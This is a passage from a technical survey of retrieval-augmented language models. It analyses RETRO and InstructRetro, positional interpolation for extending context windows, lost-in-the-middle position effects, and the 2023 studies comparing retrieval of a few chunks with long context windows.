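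To build the index, the researchers cut the collection into 64-token chunks and computed a vector for each with a BERT model whose weights never change. They stored each vector with its chunk and the 64 tokens that follow it in the original document. Because the vectors stay valid throughout training, the researchers could run all the searches beforehand and save the results with the training data.

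A training text of 2,048 tokens makes 32 chunks. For each chunk, the search returns the two nearest neighbours and their continuations, 256 tokens in total. A two-layer encoder processes each neighbour. The decoder uses the encoder's output through chunk-wise cross-attention, which Borgeaud and colleagues added to every third layer from the sixth on. In cross-attention, each token in one text has attention weights over the tokens of another. In the chunk-wise version, those weights cover only the 256 tokens retrieved for a single chunk.

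The model takes in nearly 8,000 tokens of retrieved text on top of the 2,048 in its window, and the extra computation grows in proportion to the amount retrieved. The parts added for retrieval made the largest model 8% bigger.

### Why only the previous chunk's neighbours may be used

A decoder-only model must predict each token without seeing it or anything after it, and retrieval can accidentally break this rule. For example, the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, and opened in 1889" has twelve tokens, counting the comma, and splits into three chunks of four.

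| The model predicts | It may use the neighbours of |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is | nothing |
| located in Paris , | "The Eiffel Tower is" |
| and opened in 1889 | "located in Paris ," |

If the model could use the second chunk's neighbours while predicting that chunk, it would learn to copy from them. The search would have looked for text similar to "located in Paris,", so the results would probably contain the word "Paris". The model could not copy this way when it later wrote its own text, because the search would need a chunk that had not been written yet.

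Using the neighbours of the first chunk causes no leak. A neighbour such as "The Eiffel Tower stands" adds little by itself, but its stored continuation may well include "in Paris". To prevent leaks, Borgeaud and colleagues also discarded any neighbour from the document the model was training on, because its continuation could be the text the model had to predict.

The third row also shows a weakness of the design. The chunk "Located in Paris," does not mention the tower, so its neighbours could be about the Louvre. A 64-token chunk usually contains more information about its topic, and ordinary attention still carries over information from earlier neighbours.

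### What RETRO gained in prediction and in answers

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text from the Pile, a mixed collection of test texts, about as well as the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1. Borgeaud and colleagues estimated that retrieval helped about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters.

Some of the gain came from copies of the test text in the database. On a set of Wikipedia articles, RETRO's perplexity was 18.97 when it searched Wikipedia and 3.92 when it searched 1.8 trillion tokens. According to the paper, part of that drop came from overlap between the articles and the database that the filter had missed. RETRO still predicted text better than an ordinary model on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest match in the training data.

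RETRO was less impressive at question answering. Fine-tuned on Natural Questions with 20 DPR passages, it scored 45.5%. A closed-book model of similar size scored 30.4%, but Fusion-in-Decoder had reached 51.4% with about a tenth of the parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that T5, the model inside Fusion-in-Decoder, relies more on its encoder than RETRO does, and suggested future work on making RETRO rely more on its own encoder.

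### RETRO and GPT trained on the same text

A model with lower perplexity does not necessarily answer questions better, and the RETRO paper did not compare RETRO with an ordinary model fine-tuned to use passages. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. RETRO's code was not public, so they rebuilt the model at four sizes from 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters. For each size, they trained an ordinary decoder-only model (GPT) with the same decoder design, on the same 330 billion tokens and for the same number of steps. RETRO also searched those tokens, so both models had access to the same text.

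With 1.5 billion parameters, RETRO had a perplexity of 8.10 and GPT had 10.18. Wang and colleagues say RETRO took about 25% more GPU hours than GPT, but their figures are 25.8% and 24.4% for the two smallest models and 12.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They give no figure for the largest.

They then fine-tuned the largest models on each dataset. The scores are exact match:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
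|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT, fine-tuned with retrieval | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| RETRO++ | 54.1 | 66.7 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 67.6 |

Although RETRO was pretrained with retrieval, it scored ten points lower on Natural Questions than a GPT that received retrieved passages only from fine-tuning onward. RETRO++ is the same pretrained model with one change to its input. Wang and colleagues put the top-ranked passage before the question in the decoder and left the rest to the encoder, which raised the score by 13.2 points.

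The model processes a passage much more thoroughly in the prompt than in the encoder. A passage in the encoder goes through two layers, and the decoder can use the result only in its cross-attention layers. A passage in the prompt goes through all 40 decoder layers, and in each of them every token of the question and answer can attend to every token of the passage. Pretraining may also have taught RETRO to rely only lightly on the encoder. The neighbours it retrieved were chunks that resembled the preceding text, which often help a little in predicting the next word but seldom determine it. In question answering, the best passage often states the answer, and a model that gives it little weight will miss it.

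RETRO++ beat the fine-tuned GPT by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to pretraining with retrieval, but GPT received only the top retrieved passage, while RETRO++ also received further passages through its encoder. When a test question asked who invented the first home video security system, the top passage was about Sanders Associates, a defence contractor whose staff developed the first home video game console, and GPT answered "sanders associates". The third passage named the inventor, Marie Van Brittan Brown, and RETRO++ answered correctly. A GPT with five or ten passages in its prompt might have done so too, so the 3.2 points are probably an upper limit on what the pretraining contributed on Natural Questions.

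Fusion-in-Decoder, with a far smaller model, came within three points of RETRO++ on Natural Questions and beat it on TriviaQA, which is another reason for caution. Atlas, which the comparison omits, had scored 64.0% on Natural Questions a year earlier. Without fine-tuning on the dataset, RETRO++ scored 25.9% and GPT 24.4%. After general instruction tuning, they scored 31.2% and 29.8%.

### A noisy passage in front of an untuned model

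Wang and colleagues also tried pasting a retrieved chunk into the prompt of a GPT trained without retrieval. They tested this method on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short description.

| Parameters of the GPT | GPT alone | GPT with the top neighbour in its prompt | RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 31.3 | 24.5 | 36.2 |
| 357 million | 43.2 | 25.2 | 46.2 |
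| 1.3 billion | 56.7 | 24.2 | 59.0 |
| 8.3 billion | 72.3 | 24.1 | 70.6 |

Adding one retrieved chunk reduced the largest model's score to about the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that an untuned GPT gives too much weight to noisy text. RETRO used the same kind of neighbours without a similar drop, although at the largest size it scored slightly lower than GPT without retrieval.

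This result does not carry over to question answering in general. HellaSwag hardly depends on looking up facts, and the retrieved chunk was the nearest match to a description of an everyday scene. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where a retriever looks for passages that answer the question, adding those passages to the prompts of unchanged models such as Codex and Llama 65B had raised scores. Wang and colleagues also ran the test only on HellaSwag, using a pretrained GPT with no instruction tuning. Across all nine benchmarks in their suite, RETRO's average advantage over GPT without retrieval was between 0.4 and 0.7 points at every model size.

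### InstructRetro

Training a large RETRO model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so in *InstructRetro*, Wang and colleagues started from a GPT with 43 billion parameters already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They added an encoder and cross-attention, which brought it to 48 billion parameters, and trained it on 100 billion more tokens with retrieval from a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained the original GPT on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval.

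Retrieval made that last stage 31% more expensive. Spread over the whole run, the extra is

$$\frac{1.1 + 0.1 \times 1.31}{1.2} - 1 \approx 2.58\%$$

in GPU hours. Computing vectors for the 19 billion chunks in the database took about 3,050 GPU hours more, or roughly half a percent of the run. The low figure depends on keeping retrieval to the last twelfth of the training.

Borgeaud and colleagues had also added retrieval to a pretrained model, but they froze its original weights and trained only the new parts. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, which lowered the perplexity further and allowed the decoder itself to learn from the retrieved text.

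Both models then had the same instruction tuning, on 128,000 examples. Few of these came with useful neighbours, so the team switched the encoder off for this stage. In the tests, both models had the same text in their prompts. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA this was the top five retrieved passages, and for the other datasets it was the text supplied with the question. Scores are exact match for the first two rows and F1 for the rest:

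| Dataset | GPT 43B | InstructRetro, encoder removed | InstructRetro, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| Quoref | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

The model did very slightly better without the encoder on all eight datasets. This version is an ordinary decoder-only model that runs like any other GPT and needs no separate search for each 64-token chunk.

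The gains were smallest in open-domain question answering, at 0.3% over the GPT's score on TriviaQA and 5% on Natural Questions. Gains ranged from 6% to 11% on the six reading-comprehension datasets, where the supplied text normally contains the answer. They averaged 10% on four sets of long-answer questions about documents such as car manuals and IT guides.

One would expect this pattern if the extra training mainly improved the model's use of the text it is given. That improvement cannot help when the retriever has missed the right passage, and it helps little when the model can already answer without it, as is often the case with trivia. Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation, and it agrees with what Izacard and colleagues found with a different kind of model.

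This explanation doesn't make clear why training with cross-attention should improve how the model uses its prompt. The decoder received retrieved text through cross-attention while training on the 100 billion tokens, but in the tests that text was in the prompt. Some of the gain may be more general, since InstructRetro also scored 6.70 to the GPT's 6.44 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary chat. Training a third model on the same 100 billion tokens, with the neighbours pasted into its prompt, would have shown whether the encoder was needed.

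Neither study by Wang and colleagues includes a model that reads the whole text in a long window. InstructRetro's window held 4,096 tokens, about a twentieth of an average NarrativeQA book, so the NarrativeQA text in its prompt must have been much shorter, probably the plot summary that comes with the dataset. InstructRetro's score of 60.0 therefore can't be compared with the 23.59 that Llama2-70B got on whole books and scripts.

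### Inference, fine-tuning and pretraining compared

The studies differ in models, passages and prompts, so results can be compared fairly only within each row below. The first two rows come from Lin and colleagues, who used Llama 65B with five solved examples in the prompt. The next two come from Wang and colleagues, and the last is from *InstructRetro*.

| What was added | Natural Questions before | After |
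|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt of an unchanged model | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning with passages, for a model that already had them in its prompt | 42.3 | 43.9 |
| One passage per question, for a GPT fine-tuned on the dataset | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| Pretraining with retrieval and more passages (RETRO++) | 50.9 | 54.1 |
| Late pretraining with retrieval, for an instruction-tuned model with passages in its prompt | 37.0 | 38.9 |

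Giving the model retrieved passages added 11 to 15 points. Training it with passages, at any stage, added about 1.5 to 3 more. The gain from training was much larger for models that were poor at following a prompt. The 3-billion-parameter T5 in Atlas gained 31 points from pretraining with retrieval, and Llama 65B gained 6.4 from fine-tuning when its prompt had no examples. As with fine-tuning, the leading models of 2026 would probably see gains at the lower end of this range.

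### Whether developers took it up

Pretraining with retrieval does not seem to have become common. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) name REALM, RETRO and Atlas as the systems that built retrieval into pretraining, the newest of which dates from 2022. They note that much of the research on RAG concerns inference. They pretrained their own models, of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, without retrieval and added five retrieved passages only in the tests. Companies publish little about how they pretrain their strongest models, so some may use the method without saying so.

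Their results bear on RETRO's design, which retrieves from the model's own training text. Singh and colleagues compared retrieval from text the model had trained on with retrieval from new text, and found that the training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of the new text. A model evidently can't recall much of its training text, and retrieving it helps.

Singh and colleagues also found that, in the median case, a database with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest gain. For their largest model, that is three billion tokens, about the size of the 2018 Wikipedia. Borgeaud and colleagues had seen large improvements up to 1.7 trillion tokens. The two findings are compatible. Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on predicting web text, where a bigger database is more likely to hold a near-copy, while Singh and colleagues scored answers to questions and stopped at 20 billion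 tokens.

RETRO's architecture has practical drawbacks. It needs stored neighbours for every 64 tokens of its training text. A question shorter than 64 tokens has no previous chunk to search with, so users have to pad it. Wang and colleagues also had to choose how often to search while the model writes. Each search of the *InstructRetro* database took about 0.1 seconds, so searching before every token would add about 20 seconds to a 200-token answer. Searching once every 64 tokens avoids most of the delay, but the neighbours are then out of date for much of the chunk. Pasting passages into a prompt avoids these problems and works with any model.

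## A 4,000-token window with retrieval against 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, 2023

Researchers compared early retrieval systems with closed-book models and with one another, because hardly any model could take in a whole book or a large bundle of articles. In 2023 developers found a way to lengthen the window of an already trained model with little extra computation. The same model could then answer from a few retrieved passages in a short window or from much more of the text in a long one. Xu and colleagues at Nvidia ran that comparison and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024.

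### Rotary position embeddings

A language model computes the attention weight between two tokens from the dot product of two vectors, a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one. A larger dot product gives a larger weight. This calculation does not include the tokens' positions in the text, so developers have to add that information. The Llama models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) for this.

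RoPE splits each query and key, a list of $d$ numbers, into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates pair $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, where

$$\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, where $d$ is 128, the first pair turns one radian (57 degrees) per token, while the last takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. The dot product of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ depends on position only through the difference between the angles, $(m-n)\theta_j$. Two words five tokens apart therefore have the same positional relation at the start of a text as at the end.

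At a distance of $s$ tokens, the dot product is a sum of waves:

$$a(s) = \sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} |h_j| \cos(s\theta_j + \varphi_j)$$

The heights $|h_j|$ and shifts $\varphi_j$ depend on the query and the key. The first Llama models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, so training kept this sum well behaved only at distances below that. At longer distances, the sum can take almost any value. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted such a sum to random points inside the trained range. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 there and exceeded 8,000 outside it.

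On a set of books, Llama 7B had a perplexity of 7.20 with 2,048 tokens of text and more than 1,000 with 4,096, about as bad as an untrained model. At the longer length, Llama 7B could not use even nearby evidence, such as a fact at position 2,900 when the question was at position 3,000.

### Positional interpolation

Chen and colleagues trained the model further on longer texts for over 10,000 steps, but the distance over which it could find a fact grew only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

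Their own method, positional interpolation, instead shrinks the positions to fit the old range. If $L$ is the old window and $L'$ the new one, a token at position $m$ gets the rotation of position

$$m' = m \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

To extend the window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, positional interpolation divides every position by four. The token at position 10,000 gets the angles of position 2,500, and the next token gets those of position 2,500.25. Fractional positions work because rotary position embedding (RoPE) turns positions into angles, which can take fractional values. After the division, no distance between tokens is larger than those in the model's training.

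Neighbouring tokens are now closer together, however. The fastest pair turns by 14 degrees per token instead of 57, and the model needs a short training run to adapt. Llama 7B with a 16,384-token window had a perplexity on the books of 112.13 before any further training, 7.05 after 200 steps and 6.83 after 1,000, the last of which is better than the original model's score with 2,048 tokens. For a 32,768-token window, 1,000 steps with 128 texts each use about 4.2 billion tokens, compared with the two trillion on which Meta pretrained Llama 2.

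Chen and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a long run of repeated filler sentences and asked the model for it. After 200 training steps, the extended models found it in at least 20% of attempts at every distance across their new window. That is a low threshold, and the task is a weak test of reading.

Lengthening the window also lowered accuracy on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph, the original Llama 7B scored 76.1%. Versions trained further on the same data scored 73.2% with an 8,192-token window, 69.8% with 16,384 and 64.7% with 32,768. An extended model therefore differs from the original in more than window length, which complicates any comparison between the two.

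Later methods refine the rescaling. According to *PoSE* (2023), one variant changes the base of 10,000 in the formula for $\theta_j$, which alters the speed of each pair by a different amount, and *YaRN* (2023) mixes that variant with plain interpolation in proportions that vary from pair to pair. Some newer models avoid the problem. Kimi K3 has no position encoding, so its developers had nothing to rescale for its window of one million tokens, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) note in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*

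### Lost in the middle

A longer window is useful only if the model can use a fact wherever it appears in the text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing only the position of one document. They paired each of 2,655 questions from Natural Questions with a Wikipedia passage of up to 100 tokens that contains the answer. Around it they placed 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages that a retriever ranked highest among those without the answer. An output counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

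The table gives accuracy with 20 documents, by the position of the document that contains the answer. The last two columns give accuracy with no documents and with only that document.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No document | Right document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (4K window) | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 (8K) | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
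| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct (8K) | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was in the first document, fairly well when it was in the last, and worst when it was in the middle, where it scored lower than with no documents. The 20 documents total about 2,900 tokens on average, so they fit well within the 4,000-token window. The version with a 16,000-token window scored within 0.3 points of these results at every position.

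Position accounts for only part of the loss, though. Scores varied by about four points across positions for Claude-1.3 and by less than five for MPT-30B-Instruct, yet at every position MPT-30B-Instruct scored more than 25 points lower than when it was given the right document alone. The 19 distractors caused most of that model's loss, which is a reason to retrieve few passages, wherever they go in the prompt.

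Liu and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the U-shaped pattern. It remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, which are much easier to tell apart from the right one, and when the team shuffled the distractors and told the model so. A base model without instruction tuning showed it too. The team also gave models a list of paired random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) answered correctly 45.6% of the time at worst, but it was always correct when the request appeared both before and after the list. Repeating the question this way barely helped when the models had to answer from documents.

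Among the Llama 2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters did better the closer the answer was to the end, while those with 13 and 70 billion showed the U-shaped pattern. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, attribute this pattern to training on a mix of tasks that need recall from far back, which favour the beginning, and tasks that need recent text, which favour the end.

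### Position effects in later models

In simple tests, the position of the answer now matters much less for the larger models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-document layout with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap had been 22 points. Most models still had a slight U-shaped curve, which flattened further when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. The distractors were random, which makes the task easier than in 2023, but the U had also appeared with random distractors then, so the models have probably improved. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 still had a gap of 6.2 points.

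Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions and found no position in the prompt where the model did worse, even when the prompt was close to its input limit. In *HELMET* (2024), which used older models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, the pattern had already changed. Most models did best with text near the end of the prompt, and in long prompts they often did better with text in the middle than at the start.

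Smaller models still have trouble using evidence in long texts, and larger models have the same trouble on harder tasks. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters on 32,000 tokens of text. The models made little use of evidence in the early and middle parts. The two Qwen models among them recovered nearly all of the benefit when they received the same evidence in compact form, as a good retriever would supply it.

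Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was solved problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 lost at most four points in the middle, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 at the longest length. When the filler was unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. This task differs from finding a fact because the model has to work out which of many problems to solve. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem.

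More training on long texts seems to help. Further pretraining on long inputs made Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B better at recalling facts from the middle of texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, according to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026). The models in the 2023 comparison had received only the short training run that positional interpolation needs.

### Three models and seven datasets

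Xu and colleagues used positional interpolation to extend the context windows of three models. GPT-43B, a private Nvidia model, went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384; Llama2-70B went to 16,384 and 32,768 in separate versions; and Llama2-7B went to 32,768. Every version then received the same instruction tuning on 102,000 examples.

The seven datasets were Qasper, NarrativeQA, QuALITY, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, MultiFieldQA and QMSum. MultiFieldQA has questions about legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia articles and research papers, with texts averaging 7,185 tokens. QMSum asks for a summary of what a meeting decided or discussed on some topic, from a transcript of about 14,140 tokens. Each question came with its text, so the study did not test open-domain question answering.

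For the runs with retrieval, the researchers split each text into 300-word chunks and ranked them against the question, using Dragon, Contriever and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 in turn as the retriever. The model received the top five chunks, about 2,100 to 2,500 tokens, followed by the question. Without retrieval, it received the document itself, truncated if necessary to fit the window. The table gives the average score over the seven datasets.

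| Model | Window | Document only | Top five chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-43B | 4K | 26.44 | 29.32 |
| GPT-43B | 16K | 29.45 | 29.65 |
| Llama2-70B | 4K | 31.61 | 36.02 |
| Llama2-70B | 16K | 36.78 | 37.23 |
| Llama2-70B | 32K | 37.36 | 39.60 |
| Llama2-7B | 4K | 22.65 | 26.04 |
| Llama2-7B | 32K | 28.20 | 27.63 |

A 4K window with retrieval nearly matched a 16K window without it, scoring 29.32 against 29.45 for GPT-43B and 36.02 against 36.78 for Llama2-70B. It also used far less computation, because a text that fills a 16K window needs about 40 times as many attention weights as five retrieved chunks do.

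Retrieval also raised Llama2-70B's scores when it had a longer window, by 0.45 points at 16K tokens and 2.24 at 32K. On NarrativeQA, answering from five chunks was four times as fast as answering from the document. The best model, Llama2-70B with a 32K window and retrieval, averaged 43.6 on a slightly different set of tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k at 42.8. Retrieval helped a little on two further tasks, in which the supplied text was a list of solved examples and the retriever picked the ones most like the question.

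Unexpectedly, Llama2-70B scored higher with a longer window even when it received only the same five chunks, which fit in 4K tokens. It scored 36.02 at 4K and 39.60 at 32K, and the difference on HotpotQA was almost 12 points. Xu and colleagues suspected the lost-in-the-middle effect. They repeated Liu's experiment with both versions and found a U-shaped accuracy curve in each, with lower accuracy when the relevant passage was in the middle of the input. The 32K version was more accurate.

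That may be part of the answer, but the effect of position is hard to see in ordinary retrieval. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found it marginal there, because retrievers also rank highly distracting passages near the top, and a bad position reduces the influence of distractors as well as useful passages. The extra training on long texts may simply have made Llama2-70B better at combining passages, even though the same kind of training made Llama 7B worse at BoolQ.

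### Beneath the averages

The average of seven scores mixes three metrics: exact match for QuALITY, F1 for five datasets and ROUGE for QMSum. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The next table gives Llama2-70B's score on each dataset.

| Dataset | Questions | 4K, document cut to fit | 4K, chunks | 16K, document | 16K, chunks | 32K, document | 32K, chunks |
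|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum | 200 | 16.34 | 17.41 | 16.72 | 18.70 | 15.37 | 18.34 |
| Qasper | 1,726 | 27.70 | 28.74 | 30.92 | 29.54 | 31.88 | 31.27 |
| NarrativeQA | 2,000 | 19.07 | 23.41 | 22.32 | 23.12 | 23.59 | 24.53 |
| QuALITY | 2,000 | 63.55 | 70.15 | 76.10 | 70.90 | 73.80 | 69.55 |
| MuSiQue | 200 | 15.40 | 21.39 | 18.78 | 23.28 | 19.07 | 26.72 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 34.64 | 42.06 | 43.97 | 44.81 | 49.49 | 53.89 |
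| MultiFieldQA | 150 | 44.55 | 48.96 | 48.63 | 50.24 | 48.35 | 52.91 |

The whole document helped most on QuALITY, which accounts for nearly a third of the 16K model's total score. On that dataset, the 16K model scored 76.10 with the full story or article and 70.90 with five chunks. Across the other six datasets, the 4K model with retrieval averaged 30.3 and the 16K model 30.2, so the small gap in the headline comparison comes from QuALITY.

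The 16K model scored only 72.30 on QuALITY with the top 20 chunks, which average 5,890 tokens, or about 90% of the text, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the loss. The missing tenth may have held some of the answers. Another likely cause is that the chunks were ordered by relevance, which put a story's events out of order.

On MuSiQue, by contrast, retrieval raised scores by 4.50 points at 16K and 7.65 at 32K. Many of the articles supplied with its questions are distractors, and a retriever that drops most of them makes the task easier. Multi-hop questions are harder for a retriever, but removing distractors seems to have helped more than losing an occasional relevant passage hurt.

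The gains at 32K came almost entirely from the small datasets. Retrieval added between 2.97 and 7.65 points on the four with 150 or 200 questions. On the three with 1,726 to 2,000 questions, it raised the score by 0.94 on NarrativeQA but lowered it by 0.61 on Qasper and 4.25 on QuALITY. Each dataset counts equally in the average, so the four small ones, with 750 questions in total, outweighed the three large ones, with 5,726. A score on 200 questions can move by a few points through chance, and Xu and colleagues give no error margins. The average gain of 2.24 points is therefore less certain than it looks, though the datasets also differ in kind, and the small ones may well be where retrieval really helps.

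The average text in every dataset is longer than 4,096 tokens, so at 4K the model without retrieval saw only part of it, and for some questions the cut must have removed the evidence. Retrieval raised Llama2-70B's average score from 31.61 to 36.02, but this shows only that five chosen chunks are better than a truncated document, not that they match the whole text. The longer windows also cut some texts, and even a 32K window holds less than 40% of an average NarrativeQA book.

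Xu and colleagues reported only the best of three retrievers in each row of their main results. For Llama2-70B, that was Contriever at 4K and Dragon at 32K. The choice of retriever made little difference, with averages ranging from 35.73 to 36.02 at 4K and from 38.85 to 39.60 at 32K. But choosing the retriever by its test score slightly favours retrieval, and some of the gaps between models with and without retrieval are no larger than the differences among retrievers. With Dragon, the 4K model trails the 16K model without retrieval by 1.05 points instead of 0.76. The 0.45-point gain from retrieval at 16K is smaller than the spread among retrievers at 32K.

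Adding more chunks did not help consistently. These are the averages for Llama2-70B with Dragon:

| Window | Document only | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 31.61 | 35.73 | 34.62 | 34.61 |
| 16K | 36.78 | 37.23 | 38.31 | 36.61 |
| 32K | 37.36 | 39.60 | 38.98 | 38.38 |

The 4K results are of little use for judging 10 or 20 chunks, because ten chunks average up to 5,125 tokens and the excess does not fit in the window. The longer windows could hold 20 chunks, but performance was still worse than with five or ten. Xu and colleagues mention the lost-in-the-middle effect and distraction by irrelevant text as possible reasons. Later studies of how many chunks to use examined this question further.

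### The disagreement with LongBench

A month or two earlier, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *LongBench*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. LongBench is a collection of 21 English and Chinese datasets for long texts, and three of Xu's seven come from it. On its eight question-answering datasets, Bai and colleagues compared three models with and without retrieval. They tried chunks of 200 words, taking the top seven, and of 500 words, taking the top three, again with three retrievers. OpenAI's retriever with the short chunks came out best for all three models:

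| Model | Window | Document only | Best retrieval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 16K | 40.7 | 39.9 | −2% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 4K | 19.9 | 24.0 | +21% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 32K | 36.1 | 34.4 | −5% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that retrieval makes up for a model's weakness with long texts but doesn't help models that handle them well. Even with retrieval, the Llama model stayed far behind the other two. When a text was too long, they cut out its middle and kept both ends, and what remained sometimes didn't help the Llama model at all. It scored 25.4 on HotpotQA with the shortened text and 25.5 with no text, and on MuSiQue it scored 9.4 with the shortened text and 9.8 with none. Retrieval raised the two scores to 34.7 and 17.3. Much of the gain from retrieval at 4K, here and probably in Xu's study, came from replacing truncated text that was of little use.

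The amount of retrieved text does not explain the disagreement, since seven 200-word chunks total 1,400 words and five 300-word chunks total 1,500. The results also agree a good deal more than the averages suggest. Retrieval helped GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k on four of LongBench's eight datasets, including MuSiQue and another multi-hop set, and hurt it on the other four, including Qasper and NarrativeQA. The clearest conflict is over HotpotQA, where retrieval lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score by five points but raised the score of Llama2-70B with a 32K window by more than four.

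Xu and colleagues reported scores for GPT-3.5-turbo-16k on three datasets, averaging 43.60 without retrieval and 43.27 with it. All six scores match LongBench's to the decimal, so they are almost certainly the same results, not a second confirmation that retrieval didn't help that model.

### Model size as an explanation

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model size. The open models in LongBench had 6 and 7 billion parameters, and in their view models that small are poor at using retrieved chunks without special training. A small model with a 4K window still gains from retrieval because the window is the bottleneck, but the chunks no longer help once the window is long enough. A larger model uses the chunks well enough to gain in both cases.

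They tested Llama2-7B as a check, and it behaved as the LongBench models had. Retrieval raised its score from 22.65 to 26.04 at 4K and lowered it from 28.20 to 27.63 at 32K. The loss is too small to count as harm, since it comes from drops of about two points on HotpotQA and MultiFieldQA and changes of about one point or less elsewhere. But Llama2-70B gained 2.24 points at 32K under the same procedure, so of these two models, only the larger one benefited from retrieval at that length.

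Other results in the study fit the explanation less well. At 4K, retrieval improved the small Llama2-7B by 15% and the large Llama2-70B by 14%. At 16K, it improved Llama2-70B by only 0.45 points and GPT-43B, also a large model by this standard, by 0.20. The evidence that large models with long windows benefit from retrieval therefore comes mainly from one model at one window size. Results from GPT-3.5-turbo-16k can't resolve this, because OpenAI had not published the model's size.

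The order of the chunks could also have hurt the small model. Xu and colleagues put the most relevant chunk first, farthest from the question. Liu and colleagues had found that Llama2-7B uses text near the end of the prompt best, so this order would put the most relevant chunk where the model uses it worst. Running Llama2-7B with the chunks reversed would have tested this.

The gap between how well a model reads short prompts and long ones may matter more than the model's size. Llama2-70B read well, but its long window came from a brief extra training run. On all three datasets that the two studies share, its 32K version scored lower than GPT-3.5-turbo-16k when both worked from the documents without retrieval. On MuSiQue it scored 19.1 against 26.9, and retrieval raised its score to 26.7. This fits LongBench's conclusion that retrieval compensates for weak handling of long texts. Llama2-7B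 read poorly even when the prompt was short, so shortening the prompt could help it little. If this explanation is right, a model that reads long texts nearly as well as short ones should gain little from retrieving a few passages. From 2024 on, such models began to do better with the whole text.

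## Long-context models overtake retrieval of a few passages, 2024 to 2026

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan ran nearly the same comparison as Xu and colleagues on stronger models, and this time the models did better with the whole text. They copied Xu's retrieval method, with 300-word chunks and the top five in the prompt. They also reused six of the seven datasets, though their version of NarrativeQA had texts less than a third as long. They replaced QuALITY with another multi-hop set, 2WikiMultihopQA, and added En.QA and En.MC, two sets of questions about whole novels. All nine datasets supply the text with the question.

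### The 2023 test with stronger models

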